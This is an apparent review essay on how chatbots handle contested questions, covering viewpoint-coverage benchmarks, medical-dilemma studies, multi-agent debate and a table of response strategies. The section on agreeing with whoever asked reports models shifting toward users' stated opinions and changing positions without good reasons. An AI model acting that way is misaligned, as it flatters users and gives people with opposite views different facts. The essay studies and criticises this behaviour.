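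Of the three, Overton pluralism is the closest to a list of the main views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well eight models achieve it. The 1,208 American participants wrote down their own views on some of 60 questions, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well each model's response represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it rated the response at least 4 out of 5 on average.

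A model's OvertonScore is the average share of viewpoints it covers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on the gun control question that Stray and colleagues also used. A response that covered only support for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its number of supporters would raise the score to about 0.66.

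The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 without this weighting. Together, their responses covered only 69% of the viewpoints. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The test is also strict, because a person whose view gets one accurate sentence out of six may not feel that the response "mostly" represents her, even though a fair list could hardly give her more.

Covering many viewpoints is also different from seeming neutral. Among seven models that people had rated for political slant, those that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but a plausible explanation is that a bland, centrist reply can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think.

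Models rarely express some views. *POW* (2025) reports that most models seemed unable or unwilling to voice the views of the authoritarian left or the liberal right. Listing more views doesn't always fix this, because a varied response may include views that the relevant people don't hold, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. Sorensen and colleagues' definition also allows an answer to count as reasonable just because many people agree with it, so a list should include the strength of the evidence for each view.

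### Discussing both sides and choosing one

A model can discuss both sides of a question in every reply and still come down on the same side every time. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) showed this with 50 medical dilemmas in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. In one, a doctor must either discharge a psychiatric patient or hold them against their wishes, which may prevent harm. Twenty-five American physicians chose between the two options in each case, and twelve models answered each case ten times.

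The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of their votes. In 82% of the cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. This consistency was almost unrelated to how much the physicians agreed, so a firm recommendation from a model did not indicate that most doctors would support it.

The models' explanations nevertheless covered both sides, mentioning on average 86% of the values at stake, such as the patient's autonomy or the duty to avoid harm, with each side's values weighted equally. A related score for how much of the text dealt with each value was lower, at 0.61, which suggests that the models may have written more about the values that favoured their choice. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of the models' responses still recommended one option.

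A patient can't tell from the breadth of an explanation how open the decision was. She reads the case for each option and may assume that the model could easily have recommended the other one, though it would almost always have made the same recommendation.

A consistent model is better than one that makes recommendations at random, and each physician answered only once, so any of them might have been just as consistent. But patients can get a second opinion from another doctor, whereas everyone who consults the same model gets the same priorities. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, seemed to give autonomy 6% to 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These weights are rough because they depend on which values each option promotes, and physicians often disagreed about that. A sentence such as "Doctors are divided on cases like this" would help the patient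 more than another paragraph on each side.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) describes a similar contrast. Models gave balanced replies to questions that had no consensus answer, but took definite positions when they acted as judges. They tended to default to "no" on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, although results are mixed.

Such leanings matter because one-sided answers can change people's minds. Sorensen and colleagues cite two 2023 studies. In one, Krügel and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's contradictory advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and the advice swayed their judgements in either direction. In the other, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side, and the writers' own opinions moved towards it. Persuading people with good reasons is fine, but advice that can push people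 either way on the same dilemma isn't persuading them by the strength of its case. Designers of chatbots that commit to views should therefore make sure readers can see the chatbot's reasons and the best objection to them.

### Agreeing with whoever asked

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the claims people made in real discussions, and found that the answers covered a narrower range of views once the user had stated a belief. People who state a belief would probably learn the most from the other views.

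In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that agreeing with each user can make a model look more pluralist than it is. If a model agrees with both supporters and opponents of race-conscious admissions, its answers as a whole include both views, but each user sees only their own. They want models to admit the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position only for good reasons.

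Suppose a chatbot has said that a university's policy counts race as one factor among many, and the user replies, "That's ridiculous, it's obviously discrimination." The chatbot should keep its description, because the reply adds no information about the policy. It should change the description if the user points out that the university adds a fixed number of points for race. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that the models tended to follow the user's opinion and seldom gave good reasons when they changed position. The researchers acknowledge that people may also dispute what counts as a good reason.

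Having several copies of a model debate a question before answering may not supply the missing views. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions in which five AI agents debated topics that human citizens' assemblies had considered. The agents were as respectful as people and justified their claims about as well, but their initial opinions were only about a third as varied as those of the human groups. Human participants' views usually moved closer together during deliberation, while the agents' views moved further apart.

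Flechtner also measured whether people who share reasons share conclusions. A group can score well on this measure without reaching agreement, as long as its members' differences over policy reflect their differences over what matters. The agents' scores improved only slightly, and mostly on practical topics rather than ethically contested ones. Assigning them different personas didn't reproduce what happens in human groups. A discussion between copies of a model is therefore a poor substitute for finding out what people think.

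### When balance becomes a habit

Balanced answers take longer to read. Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton pluralism requires long answers, and someone who asks about gun control on her phone may not want six paragraphs. Short balanced replies did well in the study of American issues, but each had to cover only two positions.

A long list can also overload people, as some students who explored the conceptual multiverse complained. It may not help an admissions officer decide which arguments matter for her university.

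Balance can also be evasive, because a chatbot that calls every question complicated can avoid saying which arguments are weak. A patient who asks "What would you do?" deserves a recommendation, clearly labelled as one.

The best argument for balanced answers is that people can't ask for a view they have never heard of. This is a good reason to mention that another serious view exists, which usually takes one sentence, but a much weaker reason to give every view equal space in every reply.

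### Matching the response to the dispute

A chatbot can start by working out what people dispute about the question. If they dispute several things, it should address factual presuppositions before values, because correcting a false one may change the rest of the answer. If a presupposition contains a moral judgement, through a word like "stolen", the chatbot should treat it as a contested concept rather than as a plain fact. This order is based on argument, since none of the studies above tested it.

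| What people dispute | What to do | What supports this |
|---|---|---|
| A factual presupposition | Check it. If it is false, say so and answer the nearest sensible question. If the check is inconclusive, answer on the assumption that it is true, and say so. | Evidence that models miss many false presuppositions and wrongly reject many true ones. The advice on inconclusive checks rests on argument. |
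| A contested concept | Describe the facts without the disputed word, then answer conditionally. List the main views for someone who wants to understand the debate. Commit to a view for someone who wants advice, and say how far informed people disagree. | Mostly argument, with some evidence that both sides approve of balanced replies and that models recommend firmly where experts are divided. |
| An unspecified measure, time span or meaning | Answer under each reading if a few sentences are enough. Otherwise ask one question, provided that the answer would make a real difference. | Evidence that models guess too readily, and that a blanket instruction to ask leads to repetitive questions. The choice between asking and covering each reading rests on argument. |
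| The options or the comparison | Add the missing option or name the comparison, then answer. | Argument, though the six viewpoints on gun control show that two options can leave out a good deal. |

In any dispute, an AI system should give the same facts and the same conditions to users who reveal opposite opinions. There is evidence that models often fail to do this.

Applied to the question about admissions, the procedure might produce this reply:

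> Universities that consider race usually count it as one factor among several. Some people call any use of race discrimination, while others use the word only for unjustified uses. If you think universities must always treat applicants without regard to race, they shouldn't consider it. If you think repairing past wrongs can outweigh that, considering race may be justified, although universities could consider hardship instead. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled against such policies at two universities in 2023.
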